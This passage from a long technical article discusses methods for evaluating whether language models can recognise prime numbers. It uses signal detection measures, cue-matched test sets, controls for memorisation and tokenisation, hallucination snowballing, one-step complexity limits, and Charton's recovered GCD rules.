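Chen and colleagues also read eight randomly chosen replies from the March version and judged the reasoning mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic mistakes. Among the examples they give, the model correctly rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. For 4,323, it divided by 3 and got the correct result, 1,441, but claimed there was a remainder. The final-digit rule would give the same answers for 16,450 and 9,175 and would also miss the factor 3 in 4,323, but three examples are too few to tell what the model was doing.

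The score also depended on whether the model wrote out its steps. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version of GPT-4 scored 59.6%, far below the final-digit rule's score.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Two numbers describe a model's answers on a test like this: the hit rate, H, for the primes and the false-alarm rate, F, for the composites. The original test measured only H and the semiprime follow-up only F. With equal numbers of primes and composites, and no unclear answers, they determine the accuracy:

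accuracy = 50% + (H − F) / 2

A model that ignores the number and says "prime" 90% of the time has a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (F) of 90%, so its accuracy is 50%. At any other percentage, the two rates are still equal and accuracy is still 50%. The difference H − F therefore shows whether the answers depend on the number. For GPT-3.5 in March, it was slightly below zero, which gives no sign that this version distinguished primes from composites.

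But the difference also shrinks when a model strongly prefers one answer, even if the model can still tell the two groups apart. Signal detection theory measures this preference separately from the ability to distinguish the groups. It assumes that each number provides some evidence for "prime", and that the model answers "prime" when this evidence is above a threshold. The evidence varies from number to number, but it is higher on average for primes if the model can tell the groups apart.

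Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for primes and the average for composites, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it measures response bias. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve with the same spread, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(69.1%) = 0.5, z(84.1%) = 1 and z(97.7%) = 2. Shares below 50% give negative values, so z(15.9%) = −1 and z(2.3%) = −2. The model leans towards "prime" when c is negative and towards "composite" when c is positive.

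*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same formulas to study refusals. It counts a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm, to distinguish a model that recognizes unsafe requests from one that refuses often.

The following figures are invented. They describe three versions of a model with the same sensitivity and different thresholds.

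| Invented version | H | F | H − F | d′ | c | Accuracy with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 points | 1 | −1.5 | 56.8% |
| B | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.2 points | 1 | 0 | 69.1% |
| C | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 points | 1 | 1.5 | 56.8% |

For version A, z(H) is 2 and z(F) is 1, so d′ = 2 − 1 = 1 and c = −½ × (2 + 1) = −1.5. For version C, z(H) is −1 and z(F) is −2, so d′ is again 1, but c is 1.5.

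If an update turned version A into version C, the score on a test with only primes would fall from 97.7% to 15.9%, although the model would separate primes from composites just as well. A balanced test would correctly show no change. But if the update turned A into B, accuracy on the balanced test would rise by 12 points, even though sensitivity would again stay the same.

### Sensitivity at extreme rates

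GPT-4's d′ on the revised test was 2.5 in March and 0.9 in June. That looks like a loss of sensitivity on top of the change in bias, but the June figure depends heavily on a few answers. The June version labeled 12 primes and only one composite as prime. If it had labeled three composites as prime, d′ would have been about 0.5.

The formulas can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "prime" answers in each group and 1 to the number of questions. This lowers the June figure to 0.8.

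The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small language models on factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The spread of this evidence differed between right and wrong answers in all 42 conditions. If this also holds for primes and composites, moving the threshold changes d′ as calculated above, even when the model's evidence stays the same. The comparison between March and June is then unreliable, because the two thresholds are so far apart.

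### Why cue reliance gives unequal rates

A high d′ shows that a model's answers differ between the two groups, but not what the answers are based on. The final-digit rule would have a d′ of about 3.5 on a set like the revised one, which is higher than GPT-4's in March. The rule's d′ would be zero on a matched set of primes and composites that all end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

Splitting the composites into classes helps show whether a model uses a cue or has a habit of answering yes or no. A model that ignores the number has the same false-alarm rate for every class. A model that uses a cue answers "prime" more often for composites that have the cue than for those that don't. The next table shows the share of each class that some invented models would call prime.

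| Invented model | Primes above 5 | Composites that are even or end in 5 | Other multiples of 3 | Composites with no prime factor below 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "prime" 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Final digit only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Final digit, but calls half of the numbers that pass composite | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Final digit and digit sum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
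| Full trial division | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third model combines a cue with a bias towards "composite". The bias halves the rates, but the gap between the second column and the others still shows that the model uses the final digit. A tester who looked only at composites with no small factors would see 50% and might think the model was guessing.

In the two tests from 2023, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of the semiprimes with no factor below 30 prime, but only 29% of the random composites. If it had simply had a habit of saying "prime", it would have called about 98% of the random composites prime. AI Snake Oil describes this version as almost always guessing that a number is prime, which is true of the semiprimes in the follow-up but not of composites in general. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors so that a model couldn't reject them by a shortcut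 such as checking the last digit.

The semiprime results also rule out the possibility that the model recognizes about 70% of composites whatever their factors. Such a model would match the 29% false-alarm rate on random composites, but it would also have rejected about 70% of the semiprimes. Both results fit a model that relies on the final digit, and they also fit one that tries a few small factors and often gets the division wrong. Chen and colleagues released all the replies, so anyone can sort the 500 composites by final digit and smallest factor to see which explanation fits better.

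The June version of GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern as the March version of GPT-4. It called 30% of the random composites prime, and almost all of the semiprimes. The March version of GPT-3.5 is the clearest case of a pure habit of answering no. It called about 15% of the primes prime and about 16% of the composites, even though two thirds of those composites were even or ended in 5.

Equal rates are less informative when they are close to 0% or 100%. A model that needs very strong evidence before it says "prime" will say "composite" to nearly everything, whether or not it uses the final digit as evidence. The June version of GPT-4 answered this way. If its 13 "prime" answers had been equally likely to fall on a prime or a composite, the probability of a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would have been about 0.3%. So its answers probably depended on the numbers to some extent, but 13 "prime" answers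 are too few to tell which cues it used.

### Balanced sets

Even when a test has equal numbers of primes and composites, the tester should report results for the two groups separately, because an average over both can hide a bias toward answering yes or no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. The models answered directly, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

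One of the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 54.8% overall, slightly better than guessing, by answering "yes" to nearly everything. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues calculate each model's accuracy separately on the questions where "yes" is right and those where "no" is right, and report the lower of the two, which they call the competence floor. Always giving the same answer produces a floor of 0%, and guessing at random produces 50%. Qwen3-0.6B had a floor of 9.5%. Only nine of the 29 models had floors above 50%, and the highest was 67.5%.

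On the revised prime test, the floor would be 70.4% for GPT-4 in March and 2.4% in June. The floor is designed to detect a habit of answering yes or no, and it can fail to detect a cue. The final-digit rule would score 67% on that test because it correctly rejects most of the random composites. The rule would score 0 on composites with no small factors, so a balanced set still needs matched primes and composites.

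### Reversed wording

A model that always answers "no" to "Is it prime?" may have a habit of saying "no" or of calling numbers composite. Chen and colleagues describe the June version of GPT-4 as biased towards viewing a number as composite, whereas Kapoor describes its default answer as "no". Their results fit both descriptions, because the question was always whether the number is prime.

Asking "Is 1,147 composite?" as well would separate them. The table shows how a model with each habit would answer, whatever the number is.

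| Habit | "Is it prime?" | "Is it composite?" |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "yes" | yes | yes |
| Saying "no" | no | no |
| Calling numbers prime | yes | no |
| Calling numbers composite | no | yes |

The model's answers contradict each other in the first two rows but are consistent in the last two, where only testing both primes and composites reveals the habit.

It is less clear whether language models generally prefer the word "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared several ways of asking the same questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and other versions asked for a yes or no. On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version, but answered "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first option was right.

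This could have been a tendency to disagree, so Braun also asked the models whether they disagreed that the first option was right. Four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version, and Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" whatever it means. But "no" here means accepting the first option, and all five models said it less often than they had chosen that option in the neutral version. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen the first option 2,129 times and now said "no" 1,476 times. Both ways of asking moved the models towards the second option, so these counts don't show a preference for the word "no". The results in German and Polish were mixed, and all five models are now old.

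Neutral wording can introduce a preference for the first option, which a yes-or-no question doesn't trigger. Braun put the same option first each time, so this preference may explain some of the change between the two wordings. For numbers, a tester can balance the order by asking "Is 1,147 prime or composite?" half the time and "Is 1,147 composite or prime?" the other half.

The reversed question should also avoid negation. Hasan and colleagues found that average accuracy was 52.3% when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when the same question used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. They suggest that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can sound like a request for agreement. "Is 1,147 composite?" is therefore better than "Is 1,147 not prime?", which could add errors unrelated to the number.

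### Answer probabilities

A model that gives the same answer to every question may still give that answer different probabilities for different numbers. Suppose a model gives "prime" a probability of 10% for most primes and 2% for most composites. It would nearly always answer "composite", so a tester who saw only its most likely answers, and not these probabilities, would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell primes from composites.

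A common summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. If we pick a prime and a composite at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the answer "prime" a higher probability for the prime than for the composite, counting ties as a half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A bias that shifts the evidence for all numbers by the same amount doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

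*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a large gap between answers and ordering on a different task. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, so judging by the answers alone, they all seemed similarly biased towards "human". But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ordered the messages well above chance, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, while GPT-5.4-mini's had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34.

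A preference for one answer can't explain an AUC below 0.5 because, as Laubrock points out, it applies to all items alike and can't put them in the wrong order. In a number test, a misleading cue could produce this result. For example, a model that relied on the final digit might call composites that end in 7 "prime" more often than primes that end in 1.

Laubrock also tested open-weight models, whose internals he could examine. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated human and AI texts well, even though the models' own answers did not. An AUC near 0.5 therefore shows that a model's answers don't use the relevant information, but the model may still contain it. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between behaviour and capability.

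When a service doesn't reveal probabilities, raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may loosen a fixed answer, but it changes more than the bias. When Cacioli raised it, the threshold moved, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 and the models gave fewer correct answers. Another option is to ask for a confidence rating, as Laubrock did, though the rating may not match the model's actual probabilities.

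Scoring a model by its probabilities removes the effect of a uniform bias toward yes or no, but not the effect of a cue. A model that used only the final digit would have an AUC of about 0.84 on numbers chosen like those in the revised test, but 0.5 on primes and composites matched by final digit.

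## Cue, recall or calculation

Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that 4,294,967,297 is composite by finding its factor 641. A model that classifies this number as composite may have done arithmetic or recalled Euler's result from its training data. The easy cues can't explain the answer, because the number ends in 7 and its digit sum, 59, is not a multiple of 3.

An answer can come from a cue, from recall of a fact about that particular number, or from calculation. To tell these apart, a tester can compare the famous composite with two obscure numbers that have the same cues. One is the product of 641 and another prime about as large as Euler's second factor, and the other is a prime.

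| Source of the answer | 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417 | Obscure composite | Obscure prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue (ends in 7, and 3 does not divide it) | prime | prime | prime |
| Recall | composite | nothing to recall | nothing to recall |
| Calculation | composite | composite | prime |

Each pair of explanations has its own test:

- **Cue or recall:** compare the two composites. A model that goes by cues treats them alike, while a model that relies on recall does better on the famous one.
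- **Recall or calculation:** use only obscure numbers. Recall no longer helps, but calculation works as before.
- **Cue or calculation:** compare the obscure composite with the obscure prime. A cue gives both the same answer.

A model can also combine sources. If it recalls the famous composites and uses the final digit for everything else, it will answer "composite", "prime", "prime". A real test needs many numbers in each column. The first column could include well-known Carmichael numbers that are not divisible by 3, such as 1,729.

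### Lists of primes

Lists of the first 10,000 primes, which end at 104,729, are easy to find online. A model that had memorized one could classify every number from 2 to 104,729 as prime or composite without calculating, because any number in that range that is missing from the list is composite.

Even a partial memory of lists of primes could affect the results on a matched set, because matching on cues doesn't control for how often a model has seen each number near the word "prime". For example, these lists include 1,117 but not 1,147, the composite matched with it, so a model has probably read 1,117 near that word more often. It could then call 1,117 prime more often than 1,147 without using a cue or calculating anything.

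Recall is less likely to explain correct answers about longer numbers. There are 900 billion twelve-digit numbers, so stating whether each one is prime would take 9 trillion tokens at ten tokens each. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai et al., 2025) gives the size of the training text for Olmo-7B, a language model with public training data, as about 3 trillion tokens. If a model can tell randomly chosen twelve-digit composites without small factors from matched primes, recall is a very unlikely explanation.

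### Famous numbers in a published test

Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, tested five models on 100 number problems around New Year 2025. Of these problems, 25 asked whether a number is prime. *A Fragile Number Sense* reports the same test, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both list Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models, but that label is probably wrong because Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 3.7 until February 2025.

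At least 17 of the 25 numbers are prime, so always answering "prime" would score 68% or more. Three of the models had scored between 53% and 64% on a set of advanced calculations and did slightly better on the primes. OpenAI's o1-mini was at about their level, and only its larger model, o1, did clearly better. Four of the five models may therefore have scored little more than if they had always answered "prime".

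Many of the numbers are also famous. Rahman copied some of the long primes from Wikipedia, and the four longest are of special kinds. The 17-digit and 28-digit primes are Fibonacci numbers. The 36-digit one is 32! − 1, one less than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 32. The 54-digit one is a Bell number, which counts the ways to sort 42 objects into groups. A model that calls these numbers prime may simply recognize them. But the models evidently didn't recognize them all, since the most common errors in the test were on large primes.

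Ten of the 25 numbers, such as 2^31 − 1, were written with exponents. This form doesn't show the final digit, but a model's training data may well include the statement "2^31 − 1 is prime". Asking about 2,147,483,647 as well would have shown whether the answer depended on how the number was written.

The models received all 25 numbers in one message, so one answer could influence the next. *A Fragile Number Sense* reports this effect in a later test with a number puzzle. Once a model had wrongly answered that one puzzle had no solution, it was more likely to give the same answer for later ones. A tester can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each number.

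### How a model reads a number

Recall also depends on how a model splits a number into tokens. GPT-4 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 1147 becomes "114" and "7", but 1,147 becomes "1", a comma and "147". Some other models split numbers into single digits.

The grouping of digits into tokens can affect both cues and recall. In a four-digit number without a comma, the final digit is its own token. In a six-digit number, it is part of a three-digit token, so the model must have learned that "147" ends in 7. A fact the model has mostly read in one form may also be harder to recall in another.

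A tester can ask the same question about 1147, 1,147, "one thousand one hundred and forty-seven" and 1,146 + 1. If the answers differ, they depend on more than the number's value. Matching answers could come from recall, if the training data stated the fact in several forms, or from converting every form into digits and then applying the final-digit rule.

### A false factorization from fragments

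Recall can produce wrong answers too. Sun and colleagues studied false statements by language models and traced them to fragments of the question. A fragment here is a set of tokens in their original order, possibly with gaps between them. They measure how strongly a fragment is associated with a false claim like this:

association = log [ P(claim in the reply, given the fragment in the question) / P(claim in the reply) ]

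Suppose a claim appears in 1% of all replies but in 50% of replies to questions that contain the fragment. The ratio is 50, and the association, which is the ratio's natural logarithm, is about 3.9. If the fragment made no difference, the ratio would be 1 and the association 0.

In one example, a model asked "Is 10463 a prime number?" falsely claimed that 10,463 is 103 × 101. It made similar claims when fragments of the question appeared in unrelated text. 10,463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10,403, which differs from it in one digit. The model may have associated part of the number with a product it had read about. Both 10463 and 10403 begin with the token "104" when split into three-digit groups.

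The replies to unrelated text make a multiplication error a less likely explanation, because that text includes no request for a factorization. The first reply alone might have suggested such an error.

Another of their examples shows the same effect with a web address. When asked to summarize a paper at an address containing "1410", GPT-4o described a much more famous paper, on a training method called Adam. It made the same mistake even when random tokens replaced most of the question. The remaining fragments included "141" and "0", the two tokens that make up 1410.

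Sun and colleagues looked for such fragments by replacing random tokens in a question, recording how often the model still made the false claim, and searching for the combination of tokens most closely tied to it. They then kept only those tokens, half of the question, and filled the gaps in four ways, from random tokens to complete sentences written by another model. On a set of questions about primes, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the original false claim 70.4% of the time, and Olmo-7B did so 29.4% of the time. With the best of the older methods for finding influential tokens, the rates were 39.3% and 25.3%, respectively.

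These rates don't prove that the models ignored the rest of the question. A question like "Is 10463 a prime number?" is short, so half of its tokens could include the whole number and the word "prime". The model would then be answering nearly the same question.

Because Olmo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could also count how often each fragment and its false claim occurred in the same document. Across all their topics, this frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the claim reappeared in their tests. The figure isn't specific to primes, but the method would work for them. A tester can search an open model's training text for each test number near the word "prime" or near its factors, then check whether the model does better on the numbers that turn up.

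### Familiar factors

Leaving the test numbers out of the training data doesn't fully rule out recall, because their factors may still appear there. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find the two prime factors of a semiprime. Their model starts with every binary digit of the two factors hidden. It fills them all in, hides some again, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.

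In the easiest version, both factors were below 2^15, or 32,768. After training, the model factored 64.6% of 1,024 new semiprimes with 1,024 rounds, and 87.6% with 16,384 rounds. For comparison, trying every odd number below 32,768 would always find the factors in at most 16,384 divisions.

None of the 1,024 test semiprimes appeared in training, but nearly all similar semiprimes did. There are 3,512 primes below 32,768, which form about 6.17 million products. Training went through almost all of these products roughly 266 times, so each prime appeared about 930,000 times on average. The model had to work out which two primes multiply to give each new number, but both had already appeared in training.

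O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the model benefits from training on other numbers with the same factors. They offer this as an explanation but didn't measure it, since they don't report a version with some primes left out of training. The explanation fits their finding that each extra binary digit in the factors, which roughly doubles the number of possible primes, also roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same accuracy. They describe the model as performing a kind of learned brute-force search.

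A better control is to hold out factors as well as numbers. The tester divides the primes into two groups and trains the model only on products of primes from the first group. The model then faces three kinds of number:

| What the model has learned | Products from training | New products of familiar primes | Products of held-out primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual numbers | right | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |
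| A separate check for each familiar prime | right | right | wrong |
| A general method | right | right | right |

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the middle kind, which can't tell the last two rows apart.

Both factors of each number in the final column must come from the held-out group. If a tester holds out 37 but not 41, the number 1,517 = 37 × 41 is still easy for a model that has learned to detect multiples of 41. The same applies to a network that only has to answer "prime" or "composite".

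A model may also fail on the held-out primes because it never had to write them as answers during training. Training may have taught it not to write them, even if its method would have found them. One remedy is to include these primes in another training task, such as addition.

With an existing language model, a tester can't control what the training text contained. The closest substitute is to build test numbers from large random prime factors. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so hardly any product of two of them will have appeared in print. But few people would expect a model to recognize such a product without written working or code, so this control is of little use for testing direct answers.

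Even a correct factorization of a new number can be luck. The largest number O'Donoghue and colleagues factored has 68 binary digits. Their model guessed the factors, and a standard algorithm completed the answer if the first 18 of a factor's 34 binary digits were right. This worked for one of 15,523 numbers. They compared the model with a rule that picks the first factor at random from the possible range and divides to get the second. That rule would succeed 0.62 times on average and has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. They conclude that the result doesn't show reliable factoring.

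### Answers that come before the explanation

When a model answers directly, any explanation that follows can't have produced the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether 500 randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime. Both models got fewer than half right. Chen and colleagues later used the same primes to compare versions of GPT-4.

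Across these questions and two other sets, GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, it then gave the justification that 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. Once a model has written "No", it continues with text that fits that answer, including claims it would otherwise reject. Zhang and colleagues call this "hallucination snowballing".

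The results on primes have another possible explanation. All 500 numbers are prime, so none of the factors the models proposed divides them, and the right answer to the follow-up question is always "no". A model that said "no" to everything would get every original question wrong and every follow-up right, which would look the same as snowballing. The other two sets don't have this problem, because the models' mistake was to say "yes" first and the right follow-up answer was "no". For numbers, the tester should also ask about true factors, such as whether 31 divides 1,147.

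When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions about primes, so that the model would reason before answering, the error rate fell sharply, to 10% or less.

### What one step can settle

Zhang and colleagues also argue that no transformer can decide in a single step whether a sufficiently large number is prime. In each step, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and writes one token, so it has only one step if its first word is the answer. The argument builds on a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one step belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, if the circuits can grow moderately wider as the input gets longer.

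The argument needs three assumptions:

- The model answers in one step, with no working before the answer.
- It stores its internal values with limited precision, and its number of layers doesn't grow with the input.
- Testing for primality is not in TC⁰.

Nobody has proved the last assumption. Zhang and colleagues base it on a conjecture that primality testing needs more than a very small amount of working memory. Their case is stronger for another of their tasks, finding a route through a network of flights. That problem is among the hardest that can be solved with so little memory, so if it were in TC⁰, every other problem solvable with that much memory would be too. They cite no similar result for primality. They also explain the conjecture in terms of factoring, although the Fermat test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor.

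Even if all three assumptions hold, a model could still be right about every small number, because the theorem concerns what happens as inputs get longer, and a table can cover any limited range. There are 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model could pass the test in one step by remembering them.

The model could also calculate the answer. Dividing a number below 20,000 by the 34 primes up to 139 is enough to test whether it is prime. No division depends on the result of another, so a network could in principle do all 34 in parallel. This becomes impractical for long numbers, because a twelve-digit number can require more than 78,000 divisions. Zhang and colleagues note that their argument applies only above a certain size, but they don't say what that size is, so the argument can't explain why GPT-4 got four-digit and five-digit primes wrong.

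### Remainders that are nearly right

A newer experiment looked at one step of trial division. The experimenter asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 for the remainder when each number from 970 to 1,025 is divided by 57, and told them to answer with only the number. GPT-4.1's most likely answer was usually within 3 of the right one, and it was more accurate at the lower end of the range. GPT-4o made similar errors, with an extra cluster around 1,000.

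The remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57 is 56. GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. Neither is possible, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor.

These answers don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. They are too close to the correct values to be guesses, a remembered fact would normally be exactly right, and an ordinary division method would not produce them. The model seems to do some kind of approximate calculation.

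An approximate remainder is of little use for finding factors. A remainder of 0 shows that a number is composite, but a remainder of 1 is almost no evidence either way, so an error of 1 can reverse the conclusion. But the experiment didn't include any multiples of 57, since the nearest ones, 969 and 1,026, lie just outside the range. A model might recognize multiples reliably while only estimating other remainders, so a tester would need to ask about both multiples and their neighbours.

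The false factorizations were also close. The product 13 × 745 is only 8 away from 9,677, and 103 × 101 is 60 away from 10,463. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 claimed that 10,733 is 3 × 3,577, which is off by 2. A model that had already answered "no" could have produced such claims by choosing one factor and estimating the other. The 103 × 101 claim could therefore have come from either approximate arithmetic or a remembered product.

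### Testing each mode separately

Current models can often answer directly, after written or hidden reasoning, or by running code. Suppose a model runs correct code for half of the questions and uses the final-digit rule for the other half. It will label every prime as prime, along with half of the composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The tester would see a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, a combination that describes neither method.

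Varying the length of the numbers makes this problem worse. A model may answer directly for short numbers and run code for long ones, so its errors could disappear as the numbers grow. The tester might then conclude that the model is better at recognizing larger primes. Testers also need different numbers for each mode.

| Mode | What the model can do before it answers | Useful test numbers |
|---|---|---|
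| Direct answer | One pass through the network | Composites without small factors and matched primes, both famous and obscure |
| Written or hidden reasoning | Many steps that build on each other | Six-digit semiprimes whose smallest factor is in the hundreds, which need long trial division |
| Code | Exact arithmetic on long numbers | Pseudoprimes for the test that the program uses |

In the third mode, a tester who can see the program can read the method from it instead of inferring it from the answers. If the program uses only a Fermat test in base 2, the tester can see from the code that it will wrongly call 341 prime.

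Instructions alone may not keep a model in one mode. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, the prompt for the number puzzle forbade code and threatened disqualification. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 complied, but the researchers had to switch off ChatGPT's code tool. A tester should also switch off hidden reasoning where the service allows it. Limiting the visible reply to one word isn't enough, because the model may still reason at length before writing it.

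The 2023 semiprime tests covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about current models in any of these modes. A repeat would need separate results for each mode and the same numbers in at least the first two, so that the scores can be compared.

The wording of the prompt also changes the method a model writes down. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,800 multiple-choice arithmetic problems, none of them about primes. In that paper, a "shortcut" is a sound method that saves work, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34. Each problem comes in versions with a strong shortcut, a weak one or none.

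On the problems with four-digit numbers and a strong shortcut, the models used shortcuts in 20% to 39% of their answers when asked to reason step by step. The share rose to between 68% and 86% when the prompt encouraged intuition and easy calculations, and fell to 9% or less when the prompt banned shortcuts. The same model can therefore write out different methods for the same problem, so a tester who reports the model's method should also report the prompt.

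Encouraging shortcuts raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points on eight-digit problems, but the two smallest models gained nothing or got worse. The problems meant to have no shortcut are also an imperfect comparison, because one published example, 47 × 40, can be solved easily by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero.

### What written working can show

Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read the models' written answers and label the ones that used a shortcut. In a separate test on 80 solutions, it identified the method correctly 91% of the time, so some of its labels are probably wrong. Even if every label were correct, the labels would describe only what the models wrote.

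Some multiple-choice problems can be answered from the final digit alone. In "What is 70 × 16?", with the options 1,119, 1,120, 1,121 and 1,123, only 1,120 ends in 0, as any multiple of 70 must. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini never wrote that it had eliminated options on problems of this type. It could still have used the final digit to choose an option and then written out a multiplication that led to it.

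Written working can still be strong evidence if it contains results that would be hard to produce without calculating. Suppose a model correctly lists the remainders when 1,117 is divided by each of the eleven primes up to 31. A model that picked each remainder at random would get them all right about once in 200 billion attempts. A plain statement that none of these primes divides 1,117 is much weaker evidence, as with GPT-4's reply about 19,997.

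Correct remainders show that the model calculated them, but not that it used them to reach its answer. It might have recalled that 1,117 is prime before it started dividing. Zhang and colleagues also saw models reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, so something other than the written argument must have contributed to those answers.

A tester who can edit the model's working before it finishes can check directly whether the answer depends on that working. The tester takes correct working for 1,147, changes the remainder on division by 31 from 0 to 1, and lets the model continue. If it now answers "prime", the answer depended on the written remainder. If it still answers "composite", it may have recalled the factors, or detected the error and redone the division. Repeating the test with obscure semiprimes makes recall less likely, and any text the model adds after the change may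 show whether it repeated the division.

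## Recovering a model's rule from its inputs and outputs

Charton, whose approach Lowry-Duda borrowed for his squarefree experiments, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. For 160 and 120, it is 40. From a model's answers alone, Charton worked out a short set of rules that predicts nearly all of them, including the wrong ones.

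He drew pairs at random from the numbers up to a million and gave the model their digits, one token per digit. The model had to write the digits of the divisor without writing any intermediate steps. There are 10^12 possible pairs, so very few test pairs could have appeared in training.

Two random numbers have greatest common divisor (GCD) k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1, 15% for 2, and only 0.6% for 10. Charton therefore used two test sets of 100,000 pairs each. The natural set contained random pairs, and the stratified set contained about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100.

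In base 10, the model got 84.7% of the natural pairs right, though always answering 1 would have scored 61% on them. On the stratified set, it was right for only 13 of the 100 divisors.

### The three rules

Charton then listed the model's most common answer for each true divisor and found three rules:

1. Pairs with the same greatest common divisor nearly always (99.9% of the time) get the same answer.
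2. The divisors that the model gets right are products of the primes that divide the base. In base 10, these primes are 2 and 5, and the 13 divisors are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
3. For any other divisor, the model gives the largest number on this list that divides it.

Here is how the rules work for three pairs.

| Pair | True divisor | Numbers on the list that divide it | Predicted answer |
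|---|---|---|---|
| 1,005 and 1,020 | 15 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| 1,001 and 1,008 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,020 and 1,040 | 20 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 |

The final digits are enough to produce all three answers. The numbers 1,005 and 1,020 end in 5 and 0, so 5 divides both, but their final digits don't show that 3 does too. Since 1,001 ends in 1, neither 2 nor 5 divides it, so the answer based on final digits is 1. The third pair requires the last two digits. Because 20 divides 100, a number is a multiple of 20 exactly when it ends in 00, 20, 40, 60 or 80.

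Charton writes that, in practice, the models learned only the divisibility tests that need no more than the last two digits. That fits large bases such as 210, where the model learned to detect multiples of 4 but not of 8. It doesn't fit base 10, where the model learned to detect multiples of 8 and 16, which requires checking the last three and four digits respectively.

The rules also account for the model's overall score. Adding up the probabilities 6/(π²k²) for the 13 divisors gives 84.3%, close to the observed 84.7%. Charton's appendix gives a theoretical score of 88.6%, but his formula for bases with more than one prime factor appears to be wrong. For base 15, the formula gives 80.3%, while adding up the probabilities gives 71.2%. The model scored 71.7%, so the rules predict the model's score better than the appendix suggests.

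Wrong answers to greatest common divisor questions are informative because many different wrong answers are possible. If a model answers 5 for a pair of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 15, we learn that it detected the factor 5 and missed the factor 3, whereas if it wrongly calls 1,147 prime, we learn only that it missed the factors.

### The same numbers in another base

A second kind of counterfactual test keeps the numbers the same but changes how we write them. The true answer stays the same, so if the model's answers change in a consistent way, they depend on the notation.

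Charton trained separate models on numbers written in different bases. In base 30, the final digit shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides a number, because all three divide 30. But 31 is prime, so in base 31 the final digit shows only whether 31 divides the number. The table gives the models' usual answers.

| True divisor | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 30 | Answer in base 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
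| 15 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
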